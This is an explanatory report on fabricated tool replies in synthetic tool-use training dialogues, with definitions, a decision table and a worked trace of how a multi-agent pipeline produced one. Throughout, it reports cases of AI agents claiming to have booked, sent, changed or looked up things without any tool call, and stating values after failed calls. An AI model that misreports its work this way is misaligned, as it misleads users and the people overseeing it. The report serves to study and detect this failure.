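# Fabricated tool replies in synthetic tool-use dialogues

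## How tool calls work and how synthetic dialogues are made

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To look up today's weather, read a customer's order or issue a refund, it needs another program, called a *tool*. Developers teach models to use tools partly with example dialogues. Other language models write many of these dialogues, with one model playing the user, one the assistant and often a third the tool. Some of the dialogues contain a *fabricated tool reply*, a tool result that appears even though the assistant never called the tool.

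Fabricated tool replies count as a fault even though almost everything else in a synthetic dialogue, including the user, is also invented. To see why, it helps to start with a tool call that works.

### One correct exchange

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses a question about the weather in Paris as its first example. Before the conversation starts, the developer supplies a tool description with the tool's name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what it does, and a schema for its arguments, here just a location. The description contains no code. OpenAI's software inserts the description into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation.

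The user asks about the weather in Paris. The model first outputs a *tool call*, a structured message in the assistant's role that names `get_weather` and gives `{"location": "Paris"}` as the arguments. The call also has an identifier, such as `call_1`.

At this point the model has only written a weather request in a fixed format, which does not run the lookup. A separate program, the *harness*, has to find the call in the model's output, read the arguments and run the matching function. According to the guide, this is the developer's job: "you must execute it and return the result."

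Suppose the function returns a temperature of 25 and the unit C. The harness puts this into a new message with the role `tool`, called the *tool reply*, copies `call_1` into the message's `tool_call_id` field, and adds the message to the conversation. The harness then sends the model the function description, question, call, and reply, and the model tells the user that the weather in Paris today is 25C. Answering the question takes two requests to the model and four messages.

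The identifier is useful when the assistant makes several calls in one message. If it requests the weather in both Paris and Bogotá, for instance, the identifiers show which temperature belongs to which city. Some pipelines also use identifiers to chain calls. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cinema booking. The call that looks up showtimes has the identifier `$1`, and the booking call gives its time as `$1.showtimes[0]`, a placeholder that gets a value once the first reply exists.

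Training data often departs from this layout. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) merged ten public tool-use datasets in *UniToolCall* and complained that the sources encode calls, arguments and results in incompatible ways. Some datasets have no identifiers, and a tool message simply follows the call it answers. Others use different role names, such as "observation" for the tool's message.

The order of events is the same in all of them, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolACE-MT*, give it a compact notation. They write a dialogue as

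C = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁, aₙ)

where o₀ is the user's opening message, each a is an action by the assistant, and each later o is the observation that comes back. An action is either a tool call or a piece of text for the user. After a call, the observation is the tool's output. After text, it is the user's next message. The scheme has no slot for a tool output that follows plain text.

### Why developers synthesise the dialogues

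Models learn this routine largely through *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers take a model already trained on general text and train it further on example dialogues, adjusting its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the assistant's messages, given everything before it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, does not remove the need for examples. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their models on about two thousand dialogues before reinforcement learning, to give them the basic ability to call tools.

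*APIGen-MT*, which presents a widely used generation pipeline, describes realistic multi-turn data as scarce and expensive to collect by hand. *RODS* (2026) attributes the scarcity to the cost of annotation and validation, and cites the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark that has only 800 multi-turn samples.

Live services could supply real results, but many are closed, costly or unreliable. Zhao and colleagues mention privacy and access as well as cost. Crouse and colleagues add that giving a model privileged access to sensitive data is risky for companies, and that even an accessible system may be expensive to query at the scale training requires. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) describes real interfaces as usually expensive and unstable. For *TOUCAN* (2025), Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues started with about 2,800 servers that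 offer tools to models. Only 871 were reachable remotely and worked without third-party credentials, and 495 remained after the researchers removed those whose tools failed on test questions.

Other tools can't be called at all because a language model invented them. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) had models invent tools for 20 domains, from agriculture to transportation, with an average of 21 to 28 tools per domain, depending on the model. They did this partly because many real tools lack clear redistribution rights. Each invented tool has a name, a description and a schema, but no service behind it.

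Training on dialogues about invented tools seems to work about as well as training on dialogues about real ones. Khandelwal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, on dialogues about invented tools, and it scored 39.75% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark. The same model scored 37.38% after training on dialogues about real tools from the marketplace RapidAPI. On the average of their other tests, the version trained on invented tools scored slightly lower, 56.57 against 57.38. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes synthetic generation as the dominant approach to training data for agents that combine several tools.

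### Three ways to generate a dialogue

The simplest setup has one model write the whole dialogue in a single pass. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, prompt a model with a list of tools, the rules the assistant must follow, the expected format and one example dialogue. The model then writes the user's questions, the assistant's reasoning and calls, and the tools' results. They produced 90,000 new dialogues this way from about 5,000 airline and retail ones. Simple rules then repaired broken JSON (the text format in which calls carry their arguments) and discarded dialogues that used tools outside the list. There is no harness, so only the prompt, the model's own consistency and the later rules ensure that a call precedes each result. Khandelwal and colleagues object that single-pass writing leaves the model to work out where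 each argument comes from, and that it often makes arguments up. Zeng and colleagues also have one model write every part, but in stages. Their pipeline first drafts a complete skeleton, with calls and results side by side, then blanks out individual turns and has a model rewrite them over several rounds.

In multi-agent simulation, three language models take turns instead: a *user agent*, an *assistant agent* and a *tool agent*. A program called the *scheduler* selects which of them speaks next. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the tool agent receives a small invented database at the start, so that an order number in one reply still exists in the next. When the assistant agent makes a call, the tool agent gets the tool's name and the arguments and writes a reply that fits the database. Khandelwal and colleagues add a detailed plan of the dialogue and a memory agent that keeps track of values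 already mentioned. The turn-by-turn method produces natural conversations, but Zeng and colleagues list several drawbacks. It is expensive, since every message requires another model request over a growing history. The dialogues' length and difficulty are hard to control, and the assistant agent writes each message without a view of the whole task. Another weakness, more important for this report, is that the tool agent is also a language model and can write a plausible result whenever the scheduler gives it a turn, even if the assistant agent has not made a call.

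The remaining option is to run an agent against working tools and record the results. Zhao and colleagues did this for four of their nine scenarios, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside services. The tools already existed and the server ran the calls, so the researchers only had to generate user questions and run the agent. Xu and colleagues used a broadly similar method to record about 1.5 million runs on their 495 servers. A model may still play the user in these records, but each tool reply comes from a server responding to a call.

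### Executed, simulated and fabricated replies

Xu and colleagues sort existing datasets by whether their tool responses are "executed" or "simulated". An *executed reply* is what code or a live service returned on an actual call. A *simulated reply* is what a language model wrote in answer to an actual call. This distinction is separate from whether the tools are real or invented. Xu and colleagues list the dataset Hermes Function-Calling V1, for example, as having invented tools and executed replies, which is possible because a developer can write working code for a tool that no company offers.

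A simulated reply can be entirely invented. Li and colleagues show a case in which the assistant calls `get_user_details` for a user with the ID `nina_cho_7712`. The simulating model has no record of this person. Its reasoning includes remarks that the example dialogue contains no such call and that it will have to compose a reasonable response itself. It then generates an email address, a date of birth and a stored credit card. This is fabrication in the everyday sense, but for training data it is an ordinary simulated reply, because the assistant named a tool, supplied an argument and got a result for that argument.

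A *fabricated reply* does not come from such a call. It takes two forms. In an *unmatched tool message*, a message in the tool's role appears with no assistant call before it. In an *asserted result*, there is no tool message either, and the assistant states in prose what a tool would have returned. Khandelwal and colleagues used instructions for scoring dialogues, taken from an earlier pipeline named ToolFlow, that include an example of each. In the first, the user asks about the weather, the assistant promises to check but makes no call, and a tool message then gives 72°F and sun. In the second, the assistant says it has reserved a table at "Luigi's Italian Bistro" without having contacted anyone. Under the instructions, such dialogues must receive a score of 1 or 2 out of 5.

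Simulated replies are standard practice. *CM2* (2026) calls simulation by language models the dominant paradigm for extending reinforcement learning to tool use. The most direct evidence that it works comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on equally large sets of dialogues from real and simulated environments. The model trained on simulated dialogues did about as well as the other on two benchmarks, OfficeBench and AgentBench, and better on a third, τ²-bench, which tests airline and retail customer service. The sets also differed in who had made the tasks and the assistant's messages, so the result does not isolate the effect of the replies, but it does make it hard to argue that simulation ruins a dataset.

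Critics of the practice object that it is unrealistic. Xu and colleagues list the lack of authentic tool responses as one of the main limitations of earlier datasets. Li and colleagues concede that a simulator may introduce biases that differ from real deployments. In one of their reinforcement learning runs, the simulated calendar's error message identified a clash between a meeting and a lunch break, while the real software returned a terse, fixed error. The extra detail improved training, but a model trained on helpful errors may encounter fewer of them in use.

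Fabricating the tool's reply doesn't change the call, which is the part the model has to learn. Once the model is in service, a harness supplies the results, but the model has to decide whether to use a tool, choose one, write the arguments, and give an answer that uses what came back. A dialogue with a simulated reply demonstrates all of these steps in the right order. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes the same sequence, in which the acting model emits its call and takes in the simulated observation before it answers. A simulated temperature for Paris that is wrong by ten degrees does little harm, because the training isn't meant to teach the model the weather. Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also exclude the tool's words from what the model learns to write, a technique known as loss masking.

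The content of the reply also depends on the call. The simulator in *PhGPO* (2026) is prompted with the tool's name and description, the arguments, the user's request and the recent history of calls. The pipeline in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) fixes a schema for each tool's return value before any conversation starts, and its simulator then writes results from the arguments and the conversation so far. If the call names Rome instead of Paris, a competent simulator returns weather for Rome. A reader or a program can compare the arguments with both the request and the result.

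If the call in the Paris exchange is replaced with the sentence "Let me check the weather for you," and the tool message is left in place, the dialogue still reads smoothly and the final answer still agrees with the tool message. But the dialogue no longer contains any call arguments to compare with the other messages, or anything that would have triggered the lookup. If a model reproduced this pattern in deployment, it would write the sentence, the harness would find no call to run, and the model would not receive a temperature.

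## Deciding whether a dialogue contains a fabricated reply

*ToolWeave* includes a dialogue with a fabricated reply in an appendix. Khandelwal and colleagues generated the dialogue with their own rebuild of the ToolFlow pipeline. A user who has just bought a field asks the assistant to define its boundary, giving the field's identifier, `field-12345`, and a polygon of map coordinates in GeoJSON, a text format for geographic shapes.

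The assistant's entire message is "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." It contains no tool name or coordinates, so a harness would have nothing to run.

The next message is in the tool's role and contains `{"field_boundary_id": "boundary-67890", "status": "defined"}`. The identifier `boundary-67890` does not appear earlier in the dialogue. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, the tool agent made up this response even though the assistant agent had not provided a call.

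The assistant then reports that the boundary "has been successfully defined (status: defined)" and offers a weather forecast for the coming week. Nothing looks wrong on a quick reading, because the assistant's report matches the tool message and the user seems to have got what they wanted.

In the weather request, unlike the boundary request, it is clear which tool the assistant meant to use. The assistant asks for the farm's identifier, the user gives `farm-abc123`, and the assistant outputs `get_weather_forecast({"farm_identifier": "farm-abc123"})`. A tool message follows with 22.3°C, no rain, a wind of 14.5 km/h and sun. A language model wrote this reply too, but the call names a forecasting tool, its one argument comes from the user's last message, and the reply is the sort of thing a forecasting tool returns.

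The weather exchange has a smaller fault. The user wanted a forecast for the next week, but the reply contains a single set of undated values, which the assistant presents as the forecast for "tomorrow". Here the assistant misreports a reply that did follow a call, so labeling the whole dialogue "hallucinated" hides the difference between the two faults.

### The definition and its two forms

A dialogue contains a fabricated reply if both of these conditions hold:

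1. A message presents something as a tool's result. It can be a message in the tool's role or the assistant's own prose.
2. No call in an earlier message could have produced that result.

A call could have produced a result if a harness could have parsed the call and matched it to a listed tool, and if that tool returns results of that kind. If the result is a tool message, it must also be the first tool message to answer the call.

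Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the result is true or plausible, or whether any code ran. The invented forecast therefore passes, while `boundary-67890` fails despite being just as believable. The requirement that the tool returns "results of that kind" matters most when the assistant claims to have changed something. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents in the AppWorld benchmark that read the environment's state without modifying it and then claimed to have completed the task. Their records contain plenty of calls, but a call that only reads data can't have made the change.

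In an invented example of an *unmatched tool message*, a user asks a library's assistant whether *Middlemarch* is in. The assistant writes "One moment, I'll look." but makes no tool call. A tool message with `{"copies_available": 2}` follows anyway, and the assistant says that two copies are in. A simple program can detect this fault from the order of the roles. The assistant's last sentence is not a second fabricated reply, because it accurately relays the tool message.

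For an *asserted result*, suppose the same user asks for a reservation and the assistant writes, "Done. I've reserved a copy for you, and your pickup code is 4471." The dialogue has no call or tool message. The roles alternate as usual, so a reader or a program has to understand the sentence to notice that the assistant could not have known the code.

Asserted results also occur when agents do real work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent a message or completed a booking when their records contained no such action. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls such claims "execution misrepresentation".

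*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives the closest published definition. It marks a record as fabricated if the agent obtained no tool output but its final answer still asserts an action or result that would have to come from a tool. Empty answers, pure placeholders, refusals and statements of intent don't count. The definition above keeps those exclusions and adds the case of an unmatched tool message, which can't occur in Gurram's setting because a program writes the tool messages there.

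Readers who judge an answer by whether it sounds right will miss asserted results. In Gurram's study, three annotators marked agents' records as correct or incorrect by comparing them only with a description of each task. Gurram's program, which recomputed what the tools should have returned, disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 of the 85 records it could check. In eight of those 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

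### Other errors with the same name

"Tool hallucination" and its variants are poor guides to this fault, because researchers use them for very different things.

In *StateMirror*, a study of coding agents, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) use "hallucinated tool use" for a call that assumes something false about the workspace as it was just before the call, such as that a file exists. In one example, an agent's script tries to import `DVC` from a Python package that contains nothing of that name. They confirmed 9,595 such calls among 120,801, about 8%. More than 85% of the hallucinated calls involved missing files and paths or missing Python modules and names.

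All of these errors are calls, and they usually receive an accurate error message. The field-boundary dialogue has no action a, so there are no conditions to test, and the tool message reports success. A detector built on this definition, like the one Shan and colleagues present, would miss the fabricated reply.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the hallucinations in 693 agent runs into five categories and 14 subcategories. Under tool use, it lists omitted calls that were required, wrong arguments, irrelevant or incorrect tools, and conflicting parallel calls. It has no subcategory for a result without a call. The closest is "Missing Tool", the subcategory for omitted calls, with 32 runs. But that label describes only the omission, so it would also fit an agent that skipped a search and reasoned its way to a wrong answer without claiming to have searched.

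AgentHallu's design would also miss many fabricated replies. Liu and colleagues represent each step as a thought, an action and an observation, so every observation is paired with an action. They count a run as hallucinated only if its final answer is wrong. This suits their goal of finding the step that caused a wrong answer, but in training data, an invented result demonstrates the wrong procedure even when it is correct.

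*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) uses "Missing Tool" in a second sense, for an answer that refers to an action no available tool can perform. This covers both a false claim to have booked a table and an offer to book one, though only the claim asserts a result. The generated examples were mostly offers, since 99% ended with a question beginning "Would you like" until the researchers reworded them. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) similarly uses "fabricated observation" both for a tool that returns plausible but incorrect data and for a model that runs past the point where it should stop and writes the tool's response itself.

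It is more useful to ask whether the fault lies in the call, the reply or the assistant's interpretation of the reply.

**The assistant may call a tool that doesn't exist**, such as `read_files` when the list has only `read_file`. The correct reply to this faulty call is an error message. If a tool agent returns the contents of a file anyway, the dialogue also contains a fabricated reply, since no harness could have run the call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) count the invented tool and its invented output as one fault. They ask models without any tools for information such as the current time in Park Forest Village, and check whether the models make up a `get_current_time` function and its output.

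**An invented argument.** *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant that, when asked about defects at a bonding station, made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database returned no rows, and the assistant concluded that the station's quality was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest rate of reported defects on the line that week. The assistant's conclusion was badly wrong, but the reply was genuine, because the database held no rows for that identifier.

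A reply is **misreported** when the call and the reply are both in order but the assistant contradicts the reply, adds to it or leaves out something the user needed. This category includes failed calls. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the call is well formed and reaches the tool, the tool returns nothing usable, and the model states a value anyway. This misleads the user as badly as an asserted result does, but the dialogue still shows a correct call, so only the last message needs attention in a data set. *HINTBench* (2026) tells annotators to judge an action and a later report of it separately, which is also good practice here.

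**A simulated reply with implausible content.** In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, a tool converts a printing colour (20% cyan, 40% magenta, 60% yellow, 10% black) to screen values and returns 184, 147 and 115. The usual simple formula gives 184, 138 and 92, but colour conversion depends on the device, so the reply isn't necessarily wrong. It counts as a simulated reply whether or not the values are right, because it answers a call.

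If the assistant says it will check the weather and the dialogue ends there, it has failed to act, but it hasn't claimed to know anything.

### Hard cases

*Two replies after one call.* ToolFlow's scoring instructions include an example in which an assistant calls `book_flight` and gets the reply "Flight ID not found." The assistant apologises and says it will try again, but makes no new call. The same error message then appears again. The first message answered the call, so the second is an unmatched tool message. The example also shows that a fabricated reply can report an error. Two replies are fine if the assistant made two calls in one message, or if the tool is described as sending progress updates.

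A malformed call is sometimes followed by a success message. For example, the assistant forgets the closing bracket in its request for the weather in Paris, and a tool message still gives the temperature. A harness that can't read the call can't run it, so the temperature is a fabricated reply, even though a reader can see what the assistant meant. Some harnesses repair small errors. If the log shows that the harness repaired and ran this call, the reply is an executed reply and only the stored call is wrong.

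Simulated replies have no execution log, so the sensible standard is the harness that the trained model will work with. This standard also applies to a call that the harness can read but that breaks the tool's schema. The checker in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) rejects any call with an undeclared argument or a missing required one. Under a harness that strict, a success message after such a call is fabricated. If the harness instead passes every call to the tool, the tool might have handled this one, and the fault lies in the arguments, not the reply.

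*AgentAM* (2026) presents an assistant for metal 3D printing and tests it with the tools disconnected. In 80.4% of runs the model wrote a tool call as ordinary text. In 62.9% of runs it stopped there, which leaves the user with useless markup but no false information. Only the other 17.5% of runs contain fabricated replies, because there the model also wrote a result, such as a "spatter index of 1.41", and presented it as real output.

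A result can also be fabricated when a well-formed call appears right above it. Some agents in Gurram's study wrote a call and the final answer in a single message, so the harness could not run the call before the agent stated its result.

A value in the assistant's message may come from a tool result in an earlier turn. In another *ToolWeave* dialogue, a tool creates a support ticket and returns the identifier `tkt987654321` and the status `open`. If the user asks for the identifier ten messages later, the assistant can repeat it. The status may have changed by then, so the assistant can say "It was open when I created it", but "I've just checked, and it's still open" is an asserted result unless the assistant made a new call. Values can also come from the system message, which in this dialogue gives the current date and time.

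A faulty script that converts a data set to another format can drop the tool calls and keep the replies, which then look fabricated because no call matches them. If the original data set contains the call, the reply wasn't fabricated and the script needs fixing. A conversion error is more likely if the tool messages carry a `tool_call_id` that appears nowhere else in the file, or if every dialogue from one source has the same fault.

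Without the original file, it may be impossible to tell whether a reply was fabricated. Of the 33,583 records that Gurram scored, 12,673 retained only a final answer and a step count, which isn't enough to check what the agent had called. The converted file is defective either way, because a model would be trained on the same sequence whether or not the reply was fabricated.

Losing the tool's reply is less serious than losing the call. Ivanov and colleagues found that many dialogues in their source data broke off right after the call, and they had a language model write the missing replies. Because the calls were present, these are ordinary simulated replies.

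An assistant that names the capital of France from memory or works out a colour conversion itself has not fabricated a tool reply, even if a suitable tool was available. It has fabricated one if it credits a tool it didn't call, for example by saying "I looked it up", even if the answer is right. If the model can't know a fact without a tool, such as the current time in a particular village or a customer's balance, then simply stating it without a call also counts as fabrication, because the user can only take it as the result of a lookup.

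Some questions fall in between, because a language model can make an educated guess at the answer. *AgentAM* reports a repeat of its test with a neutral prompt, in which 90% of the answers to 505 requests for a predictive model's output still gave figures, verdicts on defects or recommended settings. Only 5% presented these as the output of a model or database. Counting only that 5% as fabricated replies seems too narrow, because the users had asked for the predictive model's output and would naturally assume that a bare number came from it. An answer that the assistant clearly labels as its own estimate should not count.

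### Decision table

"Runnable" in the table means that the harness can read the call and match it to a tool on the list.

| What the dialogue contains | Fabricated reply? | Reason or better name |
|---|---|---|
| A tool message with no call before it | Yes | Unmatched tool message |
| A claimed action or lookup with no call and no tool message | Yes | Asserted result |
| Calls that only read data, then a claim to have changed something | Yes | Asserted result; no call could have made the change |
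| A call and its result in the same assistant message | Yes | Asserted result; the harness had not run the call |
| A second tool message after a single call | Yes, unless the tool sends several | Unmatched tool message |
| A call that is not runnable, then a success message | Yes, unless a log shows that the harness repaired and ran it | Unmatched tool message, plus a faulty call |
| A call that is not runnable, then an error message | No | Faulty call |
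| A runnable call with an invented argument, then a reply to it | No | Invented argument |
| A runnable call, then an implausible reply from a language model | No | Poor simulated reply |
| A runnable call and a reply that the assistant distorts, or a failure that it reports as success | No | Misreported reply |
| A promise to act and no result | No | Missing call |
| A value from an earlier reply, the user or the system message | No, unless the assistant claims a new lookup | Grounded statement |
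| General knowledge or the assistant's own calculation | No, unless the assistant credits a tool | Answer without a tool |
| A tool message without a call, where the original file has the call | No | Conversion error |
| A tool message without a call, where the original file is lost | Unknown | Unmatched tool message of unknown origin |

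## Tracing how a pipeline produces fabricated replies

The field-boundary dialogue came from a rebuilt copy of ToolFlow, the pipeline that Wang, Zeng and colleagues presented in *TOOLFLOW* (2024). Newer pipelines produce better training data, but some of them still divide the work among agents as ToolFlow does. The original article also prints the agents' prompts, so a reader can trace the fault from one agent to the next.

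### The ToolFlow design

Wang and colleagues wanted dialogues that sound less like a string of unrelated requests. They started with more than 16,000 web interfaces from an existing collection, ToolBench, and had a small language model rewrite each description as JSON. A program then linked the tools into a graph. It turned the name and description of every argument and return value into a vector p, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compared vectors by their cosine similarity:

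cos(p, q) = p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

The program linked two tools if an argument of one had a similarity above 0.82 to an argument or return value of the other. For example, `book_flight` and `get_weather` are related because both need a location. A random walk along the links picked a few tools that could plausibly come up in the same conversation.

Next, GPT-4 wrote a plan with a numbered list of the user's requests, each either a "tool call request" or "chitchat". In the prompt's example, the user reserves a meeting room, changes the reservation, and then chats about having too many meetings. GPT-4 had to describe the requests in general terms, "without specifying the names of tools to be called".

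Three agents, also played by GPT-4, acted out the plan. The user agent checked which step the dialogue had reached and wrote the next request. The assistant agent decided whether the request needed a tool. If it did, the agent asked for any missing arguments, or wrote a call if none were missing. The tool agent made up a result from the tool's documentation and the call. The agents continued until they finished the plan or reached a turn limit. A rule-based filter then removed poor dialogues. It mainly checked the format of the calls, but also looked for incomplete dialogues and "missing tool call turns".

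The pipeline produced 8,000 dialogues with 21,069 calls. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on them raised its score on an earlier, single-turn version of the Berkeley benchmark from 78.14% to 82.57%. A year later, *LoopTool* (2025) still used the same four roles of planner, user agent, assistant agent and tool agent, with a high-level outline to guide the user agent.

### Replaying the field-boundary failure

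Khandelwal and colleagues print the finished dialogue, but not its plan, the agents' raw outputs or the scheduler's rule. The replay below therefore uses the published ToolFlow prompts to fill some of the gaps.

The user agent's request gave the field's identifier and the coordinates, so the assistant agent had nothing left to ask and should have written a tool call.

It wrote only "Sure, defining the boundary for field field-12345 now." The prompt may have encouraged this. Only one of its three example replies includes a tool call, and it opens with "Sure, I will help you book a flight. Please wait a moment." The tool's name and arguments follow in the same message. A model imitating this example has to write what sounds like a complete reply and then continue with the call. The sentence about the boundary resembles the example's opening without the call. This is a guess from the wording,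 because neither team tested the prompt without the polite opening.

The scheduler then selected the tool agent. It didn't do this after every assistant message. Later in the dialogue, when the assistant agent asked for the farm's identifier, the user agent spoke next. Something in the pipeline therefore distinguished announcements from questions, but didn't require a tool call before giving the tool agent a turn. A rule that looks for a question mark would do this, as would a language model that chooses the next speaker.

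The tool agent's prompt begins "Now, you are to act as a tool" and has two slots, one for the tool definitions and one for the call. There was no call to insert, so the second slot was presumably empty or held the assistant's sentence. The agent would still have had the definitions. The sample definition in the ToolFlow article, for a currency tool, lists the fields the tool returns as well as its arguments. If the boundary tool's definition listed `field_boundary_id` and `status` in the same way, the agent only had to fill in two values.

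The prompt also has no instruction for handling a missing call. It requires JSON that a program can load and rules out "any additional analysis or explanation". The tool agent could have returned an error as JSON, but the prompt doesn't suggest this. The requested format includes a tool name next to each result. If the rebuilt pipeline kept this format, the agent must have supplied the name itself. The pipeline must then have discarded the name, because the stored message contains only the result.

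The assistant agent then based its reply on the tool's return value, as instructed in its prompt. The user agent was instructed to make a new request once the assistant had returned a result, so the dialogue moved on to the weather forecast. Neither agent had a reason to go back to the missing call.

A filter would have removed the dialogue only if it looked for a call before each tool message. The dialogue passes a check on the format of calls because the call for the weather forecast is well formed. It also passes a check for at least one call per dialogue.

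### No check before the tool agent speaks

The best-supported cause is that the scheduler did not check for a valid call before letting the tool agent reply. Khandelwal and colleagues document that the tool agent replied without a call, which such a check would have prevented. The missing check is still an inference, since nobody has published the scheduler's code, but the dialogue is hard to explain otherwise unless the call existed and was lost later.

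The check matters because models often skip a needed call. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a lookup, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each model could call a tool or answer directly. The share of questions on which a model made no valid call ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. These were single questions, and a skipped call does not always lead to an invented result, so the figures don't predict a defect rate for dialogues. They do suggest that missing calls will occur regularly in a pipeline that produces thousands of dialogues. The pipeline's scheduler determines what happens after a missing call.

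In *SynthTools* (2025), by contrast, a program parses the call and checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types before a language model writes any result. The sentence about the boundary would have failed the check on the tool's name.

A check on the tool agent does not prevent asserted results, because the assistant agent supplies those itself. *SAP* (2026), a later pipeline, has a separate prompt for assistant turns without a tool call, which includes the rule "NEVER claim the action was done unless prior tool messages prove it". The rule suggests that the developers had seen or expected this failure, but it does not show how common the failure was.

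### Plans that list requests but not calls

Khandelwal and colleagues argue that ToolFlow's high-level plans leave most of the work to the agents that write the dialogue, and that this often leads to repeated goodbyes, tools called in the wrong order, or tool outputs with no corresponding call. Their own planner specifies each call in advance.

The argument is plausible. A ToolFlow plan might include the user's wish to define a field's boundary, but it doesn't specify that the next assistant message must call a particular tool with two particular arguments, so a program has nothing to compare that message with. Small talk makes checking harder, because many assistant messages rightly contain no call. Wang and colleagues found that adding plans to the pipeline reduced the number of calls from 25,158 to 21,069 in sets of 8,000 dialogues, because the planned dialogues contained more small talk.

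However, the plan labels each request as chitchat or a tool call request. A scheduler could use this label to hold the dialogue at a tool request until a call appears, but the ToolFlow article doesn't mention doing so. A vague plan thus makes an omitted call more likely and harder to notice, but the dialogue contains an unmatched tool message only if the tool agent then produces a message without a call.

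The evidence for this cause is the judgement of researchers who inspected the dialogues. They also replaced their detailed planner with a ToolFlow-style one, but measured the trained model's benchmark score, not the number of fabricated replies. The score could have fallen for any of the reasons they list.

Checks on the finished dialogue may not make up for a vague plan. The rule-based stage in *LoopTool* checks each call's syntax, required parameters, parameter types and fit with the tool's schema. These checks apply only to calls that are present, so they can't detect an omitted one. In a second stage, a language model checks the dialogue and might catch the omission.

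### One model writing every role

When one model writes the whole dialogue in a single pass, there is no scheduler, and no program runs between the call and the result.

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from an online course on agents, shows a model fabricating a tool's reply. The prompt describes a weather tool and a format in which a "Thought" leads to an "Action", and an "Observation" then gives the action's result. Asked about the weather in London, Llama-4-Scout wrote a correct action in JSON. Although no tool had run, it then wrote an observation of partly cloudy skies and 12°C, followed by a final answer with the same figures.

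The lesson then sets "Observation:" as a *stop sequence*, a string at which the serving software ends the model's output, so the output ends after the action. The course's program runs the function, which returns sunny weather with low temperatures, and the model uses that result in its next answer.

A model that writes training dialogues in one pass doesn't stop to wait for tool results, because it is supposed to write them too. If it writes the call first, the result is an ordinary simulated reply. But it could just as easily go from "Let me check" to the result and leave out the call. The simple cleaning rules that Li and colleagues apply to such dialogues, for instance, don't include a check for missing calls.

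The claim that one-pass writing produces fabricated replies in training data is an inference from the method's design. Khandelwal and colleagues criticise single-pass generation for invented arguments, not invented results. One-pass writing could even have an advantage over ToolFlow, because a single model writing the whole dialogue can use its earlier output to determine whether it has written a call, and no scheduler forces it to continue in the tool's role. Settling the question would require counting fabricated replies from both methods with the same model and tools.

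### Calls lost in serving and conversion

Sometimes the software around the model is at fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an open model from the company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a program for running language models. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced about 1,300 successful tool calls. Under vLLM, only 218 of more than 1,200 potential calls succeeded.

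Kimi K2 never wrote most of the missing calls. A *chat template* converts the list of messages into the fixed input layout a model requires. vLLM dropped a setting that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, and without that marker, Kimi K2 continued the conversation as plain text.

In other cases the model wrote an otherwise valid call, but vLLM discarded it because its parser expected identifiers such as `functions.search:2` and crashed on `search:2`. According to the Kimi team, identifiers in the wrong format earlier in a conversation can lead the model to imitate them. After fixes to the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000.

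NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports a related fault in another serving system. With Kimi K2.6, 22 of 36 test requests failed, 18 of them because the system mishandled the model's output. It left tool-call syntax in the model's reasoning text instead of converting it to a structured call, and sent some final answers to the wrong field. A later build removed these failures. The size of the problem depends heavily on the model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 46 of its tests on the same release.

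Both reports concern models that answer requests, not pipelines that write dialogues. But an assistant agent usually runs on the same kind of serving software, so the faults could reach a data set in two ways. If a bad template stops the agent from writing a call, the scheduler receives plain text, as in the field-boundary dialogue. If the parser loses a call that the agent did write, a tool agent that reads the raw text may still reply to it properly, while the program that saves the dialogue keeps only the parsed message. The file then contains a tool message with no call before it, although neither agent made a mistake. The same could happen with calls left in the assistant's reasoning if the pipeline saves only the visible text.

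The loss of tool calls during serving is therefore well documented, but its effect on training dialogues is inferred. The claim that conversion scripts drop calls is also an inference, based on the incompatible formats of public data sets. A pipeline should keep raw model outputs, because they are the best way to tell whether one of these faults removed a call or the agent never made it.

### The same failure in running agents

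Gurram provides the best measurements of a closely related failure. Gurram tested 13 models as agents with simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. Each ran in a text-based loop like the one in the Hugging Face lesson. The prompt listed the tools' names and descriptions but not their argument schemas, and a program searched the model's text for an action to run.

The fabrication rates come from 200 tasks per model, or 50 for three of the models. In these runs, Gurram studied how errors spread by replacing one argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The replacement can't account for the fabrications, because an agent that ran no tool had no result to corrupt.

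The table shows the share of runs with a tool call, and the share in which the agent received no tool output but still reported a result. The fabrication rates are lower bounds because the counting rule misses some cases.

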